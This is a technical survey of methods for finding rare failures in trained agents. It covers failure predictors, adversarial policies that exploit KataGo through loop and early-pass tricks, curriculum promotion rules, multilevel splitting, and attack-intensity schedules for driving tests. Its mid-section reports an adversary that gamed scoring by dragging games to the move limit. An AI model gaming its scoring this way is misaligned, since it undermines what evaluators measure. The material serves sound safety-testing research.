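1. During training, the tester records each episode's starting conditions x, a description θ of the policy at that moment, and whether the episode ended in failure. The description gives the fraction of training completed and, where the training method adds noise to the actions, the amount of noise.
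2. The tester discards the earliest episodes, when the agent failed very often. For a simulated racing car, this left the last 150,000 episodes, and for the humanoid the last 200,000.
3. A neural network learns to predict the probability of failure from x and θ together.
4. To test the target, a program draws many starting conditions from the distribution expected in use (1,000 for the car and 10,000 for the humanoid) and ranks them by predicted failure.
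5. The target runs once from the highest-ranked condition. If it succeeds, the program draws a new set and repeats the process until the target fails.

Training already produces the records, so only the last step needs new simulations. Drawing a new set each time also limits the damage from errors in the predictor. If the program kept rerunning the single condition with the highest prediction, one badly overestimated condition could use up the whole budget.

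The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, with the range over five separately trained agents in brackets.

| Search method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Replaying conditions that caused failures in training | No improvement | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

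The time saving is smaller because the predictor has to be trained. For the humanoid, random sampling took an average of 77 hours to find a failure. Using the predictor took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training, which is 61 times faster including training. For driving, it was 27 times faster.

Ranking more candidates helped further. For the humanoid, the median was 173 episodes when the program chose the best of 1,000 starting conditions, 33 when it chose from 10,000, and 11 when it chose from 100,000.

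Replaying old failures worked much less well than predicting new ones. For one humanoid, none of the conditions that had caused failures in training caused them again, so the search had to fall back on random sampling. As in the parking experiment by Xu and colleagues, an individual failure often disappears with further training, but the pattern across thousands of failures can still show where the finished agent is weak.

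Each humanoid target was the agent's most reliable saved version, which was not necessarily its last, so some of the predictor's training data may have come from versions later than the target. A tester who wants to test an agent's final version would have only earlier versions to train the predictor on.

### Why the ranking matters more than the predicted rate

Uesato and colleagues explain the method with an idealised case in which the probability of failure is a product of two functions:

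f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ).

Here g(x) describes how dangerous the starting conditions are, and h(θ) describes how prone the policy is to failure. Suppose the predictor needs 200 examples of failure to learn g accurately. A checkpoint that fails once in 100 episodes produces them in 20,000 episodes, while a target that fails once in 10,000 would take two million, or 100 times as many.

The target's level, h(θ), is still hard to estimate because the target rarely fails. But an error in the level does not affect the search, even if the predictor gives 0.1 when the true value is 0.005.

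| Situation at the crossing | g(x) | True chance of failure | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian hidden by a van | 0.8 | 0.4% | 8% |
| Pedestrian in plain view | 0.1 | 0.05% | 1% |
| Empty crossing | 0.001 | 0.0005% | 0.01% |

Every prediction is wrong by the same factor, so their order is unchanged and the program still chooses the hidden pedestrian. This kind of error also doesn't affect the method Uesato and colleagues use to estimate failure rates.

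Real policies do not follow this formula exactly, because training can remove one kind of failure and leave another. Suppose an early version of the car crashes on 20% of wet roads and hits 5% of hidden pedestrians. The finished version never crashes on wet roads but still hits 0.5% of hidden pedestrians. A predictor that kept the early ranking would choose only wet roads and find no failures.

A predictor that uses θ can avoid this if the wet-road crashes in the records become rarer as training continues. The later checkpoints are the most useful for learning this trend, although they have the fewest failures.

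### Training an adversary against a Go program

The predictor in the continuation approach does not learn from its runs against the target. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) instead trained an adversary that kept learning as its opponents became stronger. Their target was KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones.

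KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses these to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in *visits* per move. Without search, the strongest KataGo network of the time played at about the level of a weak professional. With more than 128 visits per move, it was better than any human.

The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position, but could not read the network's weights or compute gradients through it. The adversary's own network was much smaller, started with random weights, and learned only from the adversary's moves. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

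A randomly initialised player loses almost every game against full-strength KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained their adversaries against weaker versions, taken from the checkpoints that KataGo's developers publish from its entire training history. The first adversary played six checkpoints in turn, none of which used search, and moved to the next when its win rate passed 50%. Its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's, and afterwards it won 99.9% of games against the strongest checkpoint playing without search.

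The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the modified program.

They repeated the attack against the modified program with a longer schedule of 28 stages:

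- In stages 1 to 11, the adversary played successive checkpoints without search, from a very early one to the strongest.
- In stages 12 to 28, it played the strongest checkpoint with more and more search, from 2 visits per move to 131,072.

The adversary needed a 50% win rate to move on from each of the first 11 stages and 75% after that. Training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor. That was about 14% of the computing that Wang and colleagues estimated for KataGo, or 10% by a later, higher estimate. The adversary's share of games was lower, below 2%, because each game against an opponent that searches deeply takes far more computing. The schedule therefore also saved computing by delaying those games until the adversary could learn from them.

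The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which is 76 times as much search as it had trained against. KataGo can take more than an hour per move at that setting.

This adversary lures KataGo into forming a loop of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds and captures the loop. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. KataGo's main developer suspects that information travelling round the loop makes the network count the same empty neighbouring points several times, so the loop appears safe.

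### Why amateurs beat the adversary

The adversary is a poor Go player. It plays weak moves from the start, gives up most of the board and relies on one large capture. A human opponent can see the trap and capture the small group inside the loop before the adversary closes it. One of the researchers, a novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. In more than 2,300 games on a public server, the adversary earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

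The adversary therefore beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best humans, and amateurs beat the adversary. Because the adversary is a beginner rather than a generally stronger player, KataGo's losses to it reveal a particular fault. The amateurs' wins also show that the failure is avoidable, as a reference policy would. Their games were not quite a fair test because the adversary predicted their moves as if they were KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that it would have won many more with a better model of its opponents.

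The exploit does not depend on an exact sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the same server. The expert also won after giving that program a nine-stone head start. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

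*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, points out that attacks of this kind need reinforcement learning and computationally intensive tree search, whereas MADRID, the method Samvelyan and colleagues used on football, doesn't require training an adversary. But the two methods solve different problems. MADRID can place the players anywhere, while KataGo's adversary has to reach a winning position through legal moves from an empty board.

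### When to move to the next stage

A *promotion rule* decides when the adversary should face a stronger opponent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained further adversaries against KataGo and usually required a 75% win rate for promotion. They raised this to 90% when the opponent used many visits, typically 512 or more, because each game then took much more compute.

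A rough calculation supports these thresholds. If the adversary's win rate is p, the variance of a game's result is p(1 − p), which is also the formula for learnability.

Suppose promotion would reduce the adversary's win rate to 25%. The variance would then be 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19, the same as at a win rate of 75%. If games at both stages take the same amount of compute, the adversary should be promoted once it wins more than 75% of its games.

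If the next stage doubles the amount of search, each game takes about twice as much computing, and the variance per unit of computing is 0.094. The current stage has a variance of 0.09 at a win rate of 90%, so it gives more variance per unit of computing until about that point. The calculation treats variance as a measure of how much the adversary learns, and it does not account for the possibility that longer training at the current stage may raise the win rate at the next one.

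If the adversary moves on too early and its win rate falls to 3%, a batch of 200 games contains about six wins and the variance is only 0.029, so the adversary has few successes to learn from. If it stays too long and its win rate reaches 97%, the variance is again 0.029, and most of the games only confirm what it already does. It may also learn habits that work only against that opponent.

The win rate has to come from enough games. Suppose the true rate is 60% and the rule requires 75%.

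| Games per check | Wins required | Chance of a false promotion at each check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 13% |
| 200 | 150 | Less than 1 in 50,000 |

With 20 games per check, there is a 74% chance of at least one false promotion in ten checks. Using 200 games almost removes the risk but slightly delays promotion when the adversary is ready. For further protection, the tester could add a demotion rule, such as returning the adversary to the previous stage if its win rate stays below 5% for three batches of 200 games.

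Tseng and colleagues ran into several of these problems. In one run, the schedule moved from 128 to 256 visits too soon, and the adversary's win rate fell sharply and did not improve. It recovered after they returned the schedule to 128 visits. Near the start of the same run, even a step from 4 to 8 visits had been too large, so they increased the search by one visit at a time. In another run, unrepresentative samples of games made the win rate look too high and triggered false promotions. This can happen, for example, if short games finish first and the adversary wins most of them.

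The win rate can also be misleading because of how the program scores games. One adversary learned to prolong games until they reached the move limit, when the program scored the unfinished board. At one stage, 59% of its games ended this way. Tseng and colleagues cut the share to 22% by counting these games as losses, then to zero with a larger penalty. They also found that some settings made KataGo weaker in training than in the final evaluation, so a higher win rate in training did not always mean a stronger attack.

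Spending longer on an easier stage does not always help. One adversary's win rate fell to 3% when it moved from a partly trained version of its target to the finished version with 64 visits. After more training against the partly trained version, it still won only 5% of games at 64 visits. Tseng and colleagues then started it against the finished version with 4 visits, which worked better. They suspect they could have skipped the partly trained version and saved 420 V100 GPU-days.

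This may be because reducing the search keeps the same network and many of its blind spots, whereas an earlier checkpoint has a different network. Testers can also reduce the search when they have no old checkpoints. This only works for agents that search before acting, but testers can add noise to the actions of other agents.

### Defences and renewed attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions containing these loops. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a version of KataGo using search. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

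Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In *iterated adversarial training*, KataGo and the adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The other defence replaced the convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. In every case, the final attack was against a frozen opponent.

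The table's last column gives the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the compute used to train its opponent.

| Opponent | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New loop | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
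| KataGo after nine rounds | Final adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained loop attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Each defence worked against the attacks it had trained on. When KataGo's developer added positions from the first two attacks in the table to its training data, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to zero and the loop attack's from 65% to 3%. A new loop attack then won 75% of games at 4,096 visits, after only 293 more days of computing on one V100.

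The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained loop attack won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The nine rounds also made KataGo somewhat weaker overall. The original beat the final version in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. The adversaries all used loops, and the differences between their attacks look minor to a human. A person who can stop one can almost certainly stop the others, but KataGo's network did not generalise between them in the same way.

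The transformer result shows that the convolutional design is not the only cause of the weakness. The computing share in that row is high because the transformer had received little training, so it is not evidence that the attack was unusually difficult. The original adversary, which had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

### Do weak versions fail like the strong one?

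The humanoid results support the assumption, because the predictor needed about 3,000 times fewer episodes than random sampling. It would have needed about as many if the earlier versions' failures had been unrelated to the target's. But all the versions of each humanoid came from one training run and faced the same simple task.

The evidence from KataGo is mixed. A Go expert reviewed games from different points in the adversary's training and found that its method of winning had changed:

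- Early in training, the adversary beat the weakest checkpoint without a clear strategy.
- After about 220 million training steps, it beat stronger checkpoints without search by trapping large groups that were nearly out of free neighbouring points. It still won almost no games against 4,096 visits.
- From about 270 million steps it mostly used loops, and towards 500 million it built traps that took more moves to complete. Only then did it beat opponents that searched deeply.

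The final exploit therefore differed from the one that won the early stages. But all the wins the expert examined involved a capture that KataGo had misjudged, so the adversary may have carried over a general skill at setting up captures.

The weakest checkpoint also became harder for the adversary to beat as training continued. The expert attributed this to the checkpoint's many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save its stones. So a weaker policy can avoid a particular failure more often than a stronger one.

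A later checkpoint is not always more reliable. Uesato and colleagues measured the failure rates of 50 checkpoints from one humanoid training run and found that reliability did not improve steadily. It is therefore safer to order the stages by measured failure rate than by training date.

The failure predictor depends on the assumption more than the adversary does. The predictor's training ends before it is applied to the target, so any errors in its ranking remain. The adversary can discover a new exploit at each stage, provided it wins often enough to keep learning.

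A tester can check the assumption before running the target by training the predictor on the first 80% of the training records and using it to rank the scenarios in the last 20%. If the top-ranked 1% of scenarios contain 40% of the later failures, earlier failures predict later ones well. If they contain about 1%, the predictor is no better than chance.

A long run of episodes without a failure in the target is also a warning sign. The humanoid predictor needed about 33 episodes per failure, and at that rate the chance of 300 episodes without one is about 1 in 10,000. Such a run would suggest that the predictor is choosing the wrong scenarios or that this target fails much less often than the earlier ones. The tester would need another kind of search to tell which.

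If a trained adversary's win rate collapses when it moves to a stronger version of the target and does not recover, the skills it learned against weaker versions may not carry over. The step may also have been too large, so the tester should first try a smaller one. If the adversary still fails after several smaller steps, its skills probably do not carry over, and the tester should start a new adversary or choose different stand-ins for the target.

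A version of the target may have a weakness even if an adversary trained against another version rarely beats it. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating positions. The attack did poorly against older versions of KataGo, but the developer found that older networks misjudged the same positions. The adversary had probably specialised in the version it trained against.

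The assumption can also fail without warning if the target shares one kind of failure with its earlier versions but also has a new one. Suppose the finished car still hits hidden pedestrians, but also started braking suddenly for shadows late in training. A predictor trained on earlier versions might quickly find 30 hidden-pedestrian failures, an excellent hit rate, and never choose a road with shadows.

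The humanoid predictor has some protection against this, because it gives higher failure probabilities to starting conditions unlike any in its records. That would not help with shadows, which were common in training and harmless to the earlier versions. The tester can reserve some runs for a search that uses no information from earlier versions. For instance, giving half the runs to random sampling would at worst double the number of runs needed to find a failure, compared with random sampling alone.

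## Scheduling difficulty by starting from easier search problems

A tester can also keep the target at full strength throughout and make the adversary's task easier at first. The adversary might begin a few steps before a crash, aim for a near miss before aiming for a collision, or search under a looser constraint. These schedules don't need old checkpoints, so they suit a tester who has only the finished policy.

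### Starting near the end of a known failure

Adaptive stress testing has trouble when the first failure is many steps away. Suppose a crash needs five particular disturbances in a row, and an untrained adversary has a one in ten chance of choosing each one correctly. The adversary succeeds once in 100,000 attempts if it starts from the beginning of the run, but once in ten if it starts just before the fifth disturbance. Once it has learned the fifth, it can start before the fourth, and so on.

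The *backward algorithm* trains an adversary in this order. It needs one known failure to work back from, and Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, took theirs from a cheap simulator:

1. The adversary searches the cheap simulator until it finds a failure.
2. The accurate simulator replays the same disturbances, which gives a sequence of states to start from.
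3. The adversary trains in the accurate simulator, starting ten steps before the end of that sequence.
4. Whenever a batch of runs contains a failure, the starting point moves back four steps.
5. If the adversary reaches a limit on training without a failure, the starting point moves back anyway. After five such moves in a row, the program rejects the original failure as one that exists only in the cheap simulator.

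In a 50-step run, the adversary starts at step 40, and its starting point moves back ten times to reach the beginning. Its first runs last 10 steps instead of 50, so it takes less computation to run them and reject bad candidates. The replayed disturbances do not have to cause a crash in the accurate simulator, because the adversary varies its actions during training and can find a similar path that does.

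Koren and colleagues tested the method on a simple rule-based car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The table shows how many simulation steps each search took to find a collision.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Cheap steps | Accurate steps, direct search | Accurate steps, backward with a new adversary | Accurate steps, backward with the adversary from the cheap simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
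| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| All values rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No filter to smooth sensor readings | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| No simulated lidar | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible |

With a new adversary, the backward algorithm needed only 5% to 44% as many accurate steps as direct search, and the failures it found were more probable in every case. But each result is a single figure with no range, so the exact savings are uncertain.

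The fast steps also take time. In the filter case, the method ran 112,000 fast steps to avoid 26,200 accurate ones, which saves time overall only if a fast step takes less than about 23% as long as an accurate one. The saving is clearer when the accurate simulator is slow. In NVIDIA's DriveSim, the method found a collision in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. Koren and colleagues did not run a direct search there, but at that speed 44,800 steps would take about 110 hours.

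Reusing the adversary trained in the faster simulator saved time whenever it worked. In some trials, the reused adversary found no failures, although a new one did. Koren and colleagues suspect that its earlier training had left too little variation in its actions for it to explore. They recommend trying the trained adversary first and training a new one if it finds no failures.

The backward algorithm starts from failures found in the less accurate simulator, so it may miss failures that occur only in the accurate one. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a search that pairs the target system with a proxy that is easier to run. In a robot task, the search found scenarios in which the proxy grasped a can and the target system did not. Testers should therefore reserve some simulation runs for searching the accurate simulator directly.

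### Passing through intermediate thresholds

*Multilevel splitting* replaces a rare failure with a series of less rare events. Corso and colleagues trace it to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. Unlike the backward algorithm, it also estimates the failure probability.

Let m be the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian during a run. To collide, the car must first come within 10 metres, then 5, then 2, so

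P(m ≤ 0) = P(m < 10) · P(m < 5 | m < 10) · P(m < 2 | m < 5) · P(m ≤ 0 | m < 2).

Suppose each factor is 0.1, which makes the failure probability 1 in 10,000. The search then goes as follows:

1. The target runs through 1,000 random scenarios. In about 100 of them the gap falls below 10 metres, and the program saves the simulator's state at the moment this happens.
2. The simulator restarts 1,000 times from the saved states, about ten times from each, with new random events. About 100 of these runs come within 5 metres.
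3. Another 1,000 runs start from the 5-metre states, and about 100 come within 2 metres.
4. A final 1,000 runs start from the 2-metre states, and about 100 end in a collision.

The search takes about 4,000 runs, 3,000 of which cover only part of a scenario. Plain sampling with 4,000 runs would produce an average of 0.4 collisions and have a 67% chance of finding none.

If the levels were independent, the squared relative error of the estimate would be about the sum of (1 − p)/(Np) over the four levels, where N is the number of runs per level and p is the chance that a run passes the level. Here the sum is 4 × 0.9/100 = 0.036, so the standard error would be 19% of the failure probability. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 runs to reach the same error. The real error is larger because runs that restart from the same state share everything that happened before it.

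The advantage grows as failures become rarer. At one failure in a million, splitting needs six levels and 6,000 runs, while plain sampling needs a million runs to expect one failure. *SCARCE* (2026) gives the general rule that, with a fixed number of runs per level, the total number of runs grows with log(1/p) instead of 1/p, where p is the failure probability.

*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) points out that the thresholds have a large effect on efficiency. If the tester divides 4,000 runs equally between two levels, each with a 1% chance of passing, the idealised error is 31%, because only about 20 runs pass each level. If the tester instead uses about 13 levels, each with a 50% chance of passing, the error is 21%. That is slightly worse than with four levels, and the program has to stop and restart far more often.

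The tester does not need to know good thresholds in advance. The program can sort the scores after each batch and set the next threshold so that a chosen share of runs passes. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) puts this share between 10% and 30%.

### What splitting needs from the score and the simulator

The score must be available during the run, and a better score should mean failure is more probable from that state onwards, as *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) requires. The smallest gap does not always meet this requirement, because it ignores closing speed. A car that has stopped 3 metres from the pedestrian has passed the 5-metre threshold, but it will not collide however often the simulator restarts from that state. With fixed thresholds, a poor score can make the estimate much less precise, but does not bias it.

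The simulator must be able to save its complete state and continue from it with new random events. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) reports that most simulators used to study communication networks can do this. If the policy has memory, the saved state must include it.

If the tester fixes the whole scenario before the run and nothing random happens later, every restart repeats the same run. *Subset simulation* avoids this by making small random changes to the parameters of the scenarios that passed the last threshold and running each new version from the beginning. If a new version doesn't pass that threshold, the program keeps the old one. A further acceptance rule keeps scenarios appearing in proportion to their probability in real use.

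### Applications to learned systems

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) used splitting with adaptive thresholds to test a driving policy, partly because the method can find separate kinds of failure. In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) estimated how often errors in detecting other vehicles would make a car changing lanes on a motorway break each of four traffic rules. A conventional controller drove the car, and a statistical model reproduced the errors of a neural network that detects vehicles from lidar data.

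The search began with 250 runs. At every step of a run, the program updated a score that measured how close the car was to breaking the rule. At each stage, the search discarded the 25 safest runs and replaced them with copies of other runs, restarted from the moment they crossed the score threshold. The table compares the average of five searches with the result of 100,000 plain runs.

| Rule | 100,000 plain runs | Splitting (spread over five searches) | 250 plain runs |
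|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 0.88% (±0.62) | 1.2% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 0.20% | 0.15% (±0.21) | 0% |
| Do not hold up traffic | 0.36% | 0.47% (±0.34) | 0% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.0048% | 0.035% (±0.18) | 0% |

For the rarest violation, splitting gave an estimate about seven times too high, with a spread five times the estimate. The comparison value is also uncertain, since 100,000 runs at that rate contain only about five violations. The average estimates for the other three rules were much closer, although individual searches varied widely.

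The comparison with 250 plain runs gives splitting an advantage, because splitting used more simulation. If each stage discards 10% of runs, reaching a rate of 0.2% takes about 59 stages. That adds almost 1,500 partial runs to the original 250, and the same number of plain runs would produce about three violations on average. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the varying number of runs makes efficiency hard to compare.

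Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) also applied splitting to language models in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, searching for prompts that make a model produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Answer length gives a graded score without access to the model's internals. Their method represents each prompt as a short list of numbers and applies subset simulation to these lists. It found severe cases and estimated their probability with as few as 200 queries. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the probabilities as rates in actual use, because they are for an artificial distribution of prompts.

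Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the internal activations of models with one, two and four layers. They estimated the probability, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, that a model's top choice would be a particular word or word fragment. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat the strongest earlier method on two of the models and nearly tied with it on the third. Splitting's accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution matches the model's real activations.

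### Moving a constraint

A schedule can also change how much room the adversary must leave the target to escape. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates a feasibility score σ at every step from the vehicles' positions, speeds, and braking and steering limits. A negative score means that, by this calculation, the target car can no longer avoid a collision, and higher scores mean it has more room. The adversary tries to put the car at risk while keeping σ above a threshold ε.

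At ε = 0, the adversary may push the car to its physical limits. Raising ε makes collisions harder to cause. Ruan and colleagues use eight thresholds from 0 to 0.35, spaced more closely near zero, where small changes matter most. They get this spacing by applying the normal cumulative distribution function to evenly spaced points. If the points run from −2 to 0 and the results are rescaled to run from 0 to 0.35, the thresholds are approximately 0, 0.015, 0.04, 0.08, 0.13, 0.19, 0.27 and 0.35.

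The threshold changes every 100 episodes and returns to zero after reaching 0.35. Training at each threshold resumes from the adversary saved when that threshold was last used. Training on one route lasts 3,000 episodes, enough for almost four sweeps through the thresholds.

Ruan and colleagues apply the constraint at each step because an average could hide a brief violation. If σ is 0.9 for 99 steps and −2 for one, the average is still 0.87, although the car had no escape at that step. When σ is below the threshold, or will be at the next step, training rewards the adversary for restoring feasibility, and otherwise for increasing the risk.

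Sweeping the threshold shows how quickly collisions disappear as the car gets more room. During training, the collision rate was 38% for thresholds between 0 and 0.1, 26% between 0.1 and 0.2, 11% between 0.2 and 0.3, and 7% between 0.3 and 0.35. At 0.35 there were no collisions. A search at a single low threshold would have found many collisions without showing whether the car also failed with more room. The rates depend on the adversary's skill as well as the car's, so the absence of collisions at 0.35 does not prove the car is safe there.

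### Changing the intensity of an attack

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, present SAGE, a generator with an adjustable intensity. They fine-tune two copies of a model that predicts vehicle movements. One copy mainly favours collisions and the other mainly favours realistic driving. With θ for a model's parameters, a setting λ between 0 and 1 mixes the two:

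θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ_realistic + λ θ_aggressive.

The tester can change λ, which sets the balance between collisions and realism, without training another model. The mixed model generates several paths for an attacking vehicle, and the program picks the best one for the chosen balance.

Nie and colleagues tested SAGE on 370 recorded traffic scenes. One target replayed the recorded car's path without reacting, and another was a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. The realism penalty is higher when the attacker turns less naturally.

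| Intensity | Collisions, replayed path | Collisions, learned policy | Realism penalty, learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 11% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 14% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 76% | 28% | 1.47 |

The learned policy's collision rate rose from 11% at the lowest attack intensity to 28% at full intensity. Most of the increase came in the upper half of the range, where realism also fell fastest. Testing only at full intensity would not have shown that moderate attacks raised the rate only slightly. SAGE favours paths that stay on the road and respect lane markings, but it does not check whether the target could have avoided the collision.

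A sweep also lets the tester record the lowest intensity at which the target fails in each scene. Suppose two policies both collide in 28% of scenes at full intensity, but at intensity 0.5 the first collides in 14% and the second in 25%. A test at full intensity would rate them equally, even though the second fails more often under milder attacks.

The intensity can also rise gradually during a search. Nie and colleagues use the formula

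λ(t) = λ_start + (λ_end − λ_start) · min(t/T, 1),

where t is the current step and T the length of the schedule. They use it when training a driving policy, but with a fixed target the same formula can spread a search budget across intensities. A search of 1,000 runs that goes from 0.2 to 1 would reach 0.6 after 500.

### Signs of a bad schedule

If the best score stops improving for several stages, the stages may be too far apart. In splitting, the tester can make the next threshold easier until at least 10% of runs pass it. In the backward algorithm, the tester can move the starting point back one or two steps at a time instead of four. For a constraint or intensity setting, the tester can add a value between the last one that worked and the one where the search stalled.

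Smaller steps will not help if the score does not distinguish between runs. Innes and Ramamoorthy found that discarding too many or too few runs often led to stages in which every run had the same score, leaving nothing to split. A pass/fail score causes a similar problem. In the robot-grasping test from *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, one search method did no better than random sampling because its only signal was success or failure.

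These cases need a more detailed score, which can be learned if nobody can write one by hand. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, asked people to label moments of simulated motorway driving as safe or dangerous and trained a network to predict the labels. The adversary's reward depended on these predictions when the network was confident, and more on the distance to the car ahead when it was not. In one of two tests, the median share of unsafe moments in the failures rose from 21% to 32%. This measures how dangerous the failures were, so it is only indirect evidence that a learned score would restart a stalled search.

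Collapse onto one failure is harder to notice, because the number of failures may keep rising. In the splitting example, all 100 collisions could descend from one of the first 1,000 runs. Recording which original run each failure came from reveals this. Innes and Ramamoorthy saw another kind of collapse in a learned sampler they used for comparison. For the rule against holding up traffic, the sampler produced more violations as training went on. But its estimate of their probability fell to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, when the true rate was 0.36%, apparently because it had settled on a few extremely improbable violations.

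Splitting can also miss a kind of failure at the first level. Suppose half of the car's failures, or 1 in 20,000 scenarios, involve a cyclist hidden behind a van. About 95% of searches that begin with 1,000 random scenarios will include no such cyclist, and restarting from the saved states cannot add one. The estimate will then be about half the true failure probability. The remedy is to use more runs at the first level, or to search scenarios with hidden cyclists separately and weight the result by how common those scenarios are. Repeating the search with new random scenarios can show that the results depend on the starting scenarios.

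A fixed constraint can narrow the search too. Ruan and colleagues divided the combinations of risk and feasibility into a grid and counted the cells in which they found failures. In red-light scenarios, an adversary constrained only to keep σ at or above zero covered 8% of the grid, compared with 21% for the full method. The full method also used a learned estimate of the car's risk, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from moving the threshold.

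A rising collision rate may also come from unsolvable scenarios. Suppose 100 runs at an intensity of 0.75 produce 22 collisions, of which 15 are avoidable, while 100 runs at an intensity of 1 produce 28 collisions, of which 9 are avoidable. The higher setting has a higher collision rate but produces fewer useful failures. The tester should check solvability at every stage. If most failures are unavoidable, the tester should return to the last setting where most were avoidable, then raise the intensity in smaller steps or require a higher feasibility score. In splitting, the tester can count only avoidable collisions at the last level, so that the method estimates the probability of an avoidable failure.

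## Setting the balance between solvable scenarios and revealing ones

Every policy fails in an impossible scenario, so a search that only maximises failures tends to move towards impossible scenarios. A filter can prevent this, but a strict one also discards the hardest solvable scenarios, in which a good driver would only just succeed. The tester therefore has to decide how close to unsolvable the scenarios may be.

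### The band between physics and the target

The car in the earlier example travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 6.5 m/s², so with an instant reaction it stops in 31 m. If the target takes one second to react, it needs 51 m. Assuming the car can only brake, no driver can avoid an obstacle that appears closer than 31 m, and the target can handle any obstacle that appears beyond 51 m. Only obstacles that appear between those distances reveal a fault. Ruan and colleagues call this region the *boundary band*, the set of scenarios that a driver could physically survive but that make the target fail.

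A filter can easily remove part or all of the band. If it requires 10 m of spare room, it rejects every obstacle closer than 41 m and removes half the band. If it assumes gentle braking at 3 m/s², it puts the physical limit at 67 m and rejects the whole band. The search would then find no failures, even though the target reacts slowly. The band also narrows as the target improves. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the target needs 37 m to stop and the band is only 6 m wide, so a margin that excluded few of a weak target's failures could exclude every failure of a good one.

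Ruan and colleagues write the search as a constrained problem. Let α be the adversary's policy, J_Φ(α) the total risk to the target over a run, and J_σ(α) the total feasibility, with later steps counting for less in both. The adversary should then

maximise J_Φ(α), subject to J_σ(α) ≥ ε.

Here ε is the margin that the adversary must leave, and the method enforces it at every step during training. A larger ε guards against errors in the feasibility estimate but excludes part of the band.

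### Unsolvable scenarios among the failures

Even a small share of unsolvable scenarios can make up much of what a search finds. Let u be the share of generated scenarios that are unsolvable, and f the target's failure rate on the rest. The target fails in every unsolvable scenario, so the unsolvable share of its failures is

u / (u + (1 − u)f).

If 4% of scenarios are unsolvable and the target fails on 8% of the rest, unsolvable scenarios account for 0.04/(0.04 + 0.96 × 0.08), or about 34%, of the failures. The tester could truthfully report that 96% of the scenarios were solvable, even though about a third of the failures provide no information about the target.

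The problem grows as the target improves.

| Target's failure rate on solvable scenarios | Unsolvable share of failures, if 4% of scenarios are unsolvable | Unsolvable share of scenarios that keeps this at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 5.3% |
| 8% | 34% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 81% | 0.1% |

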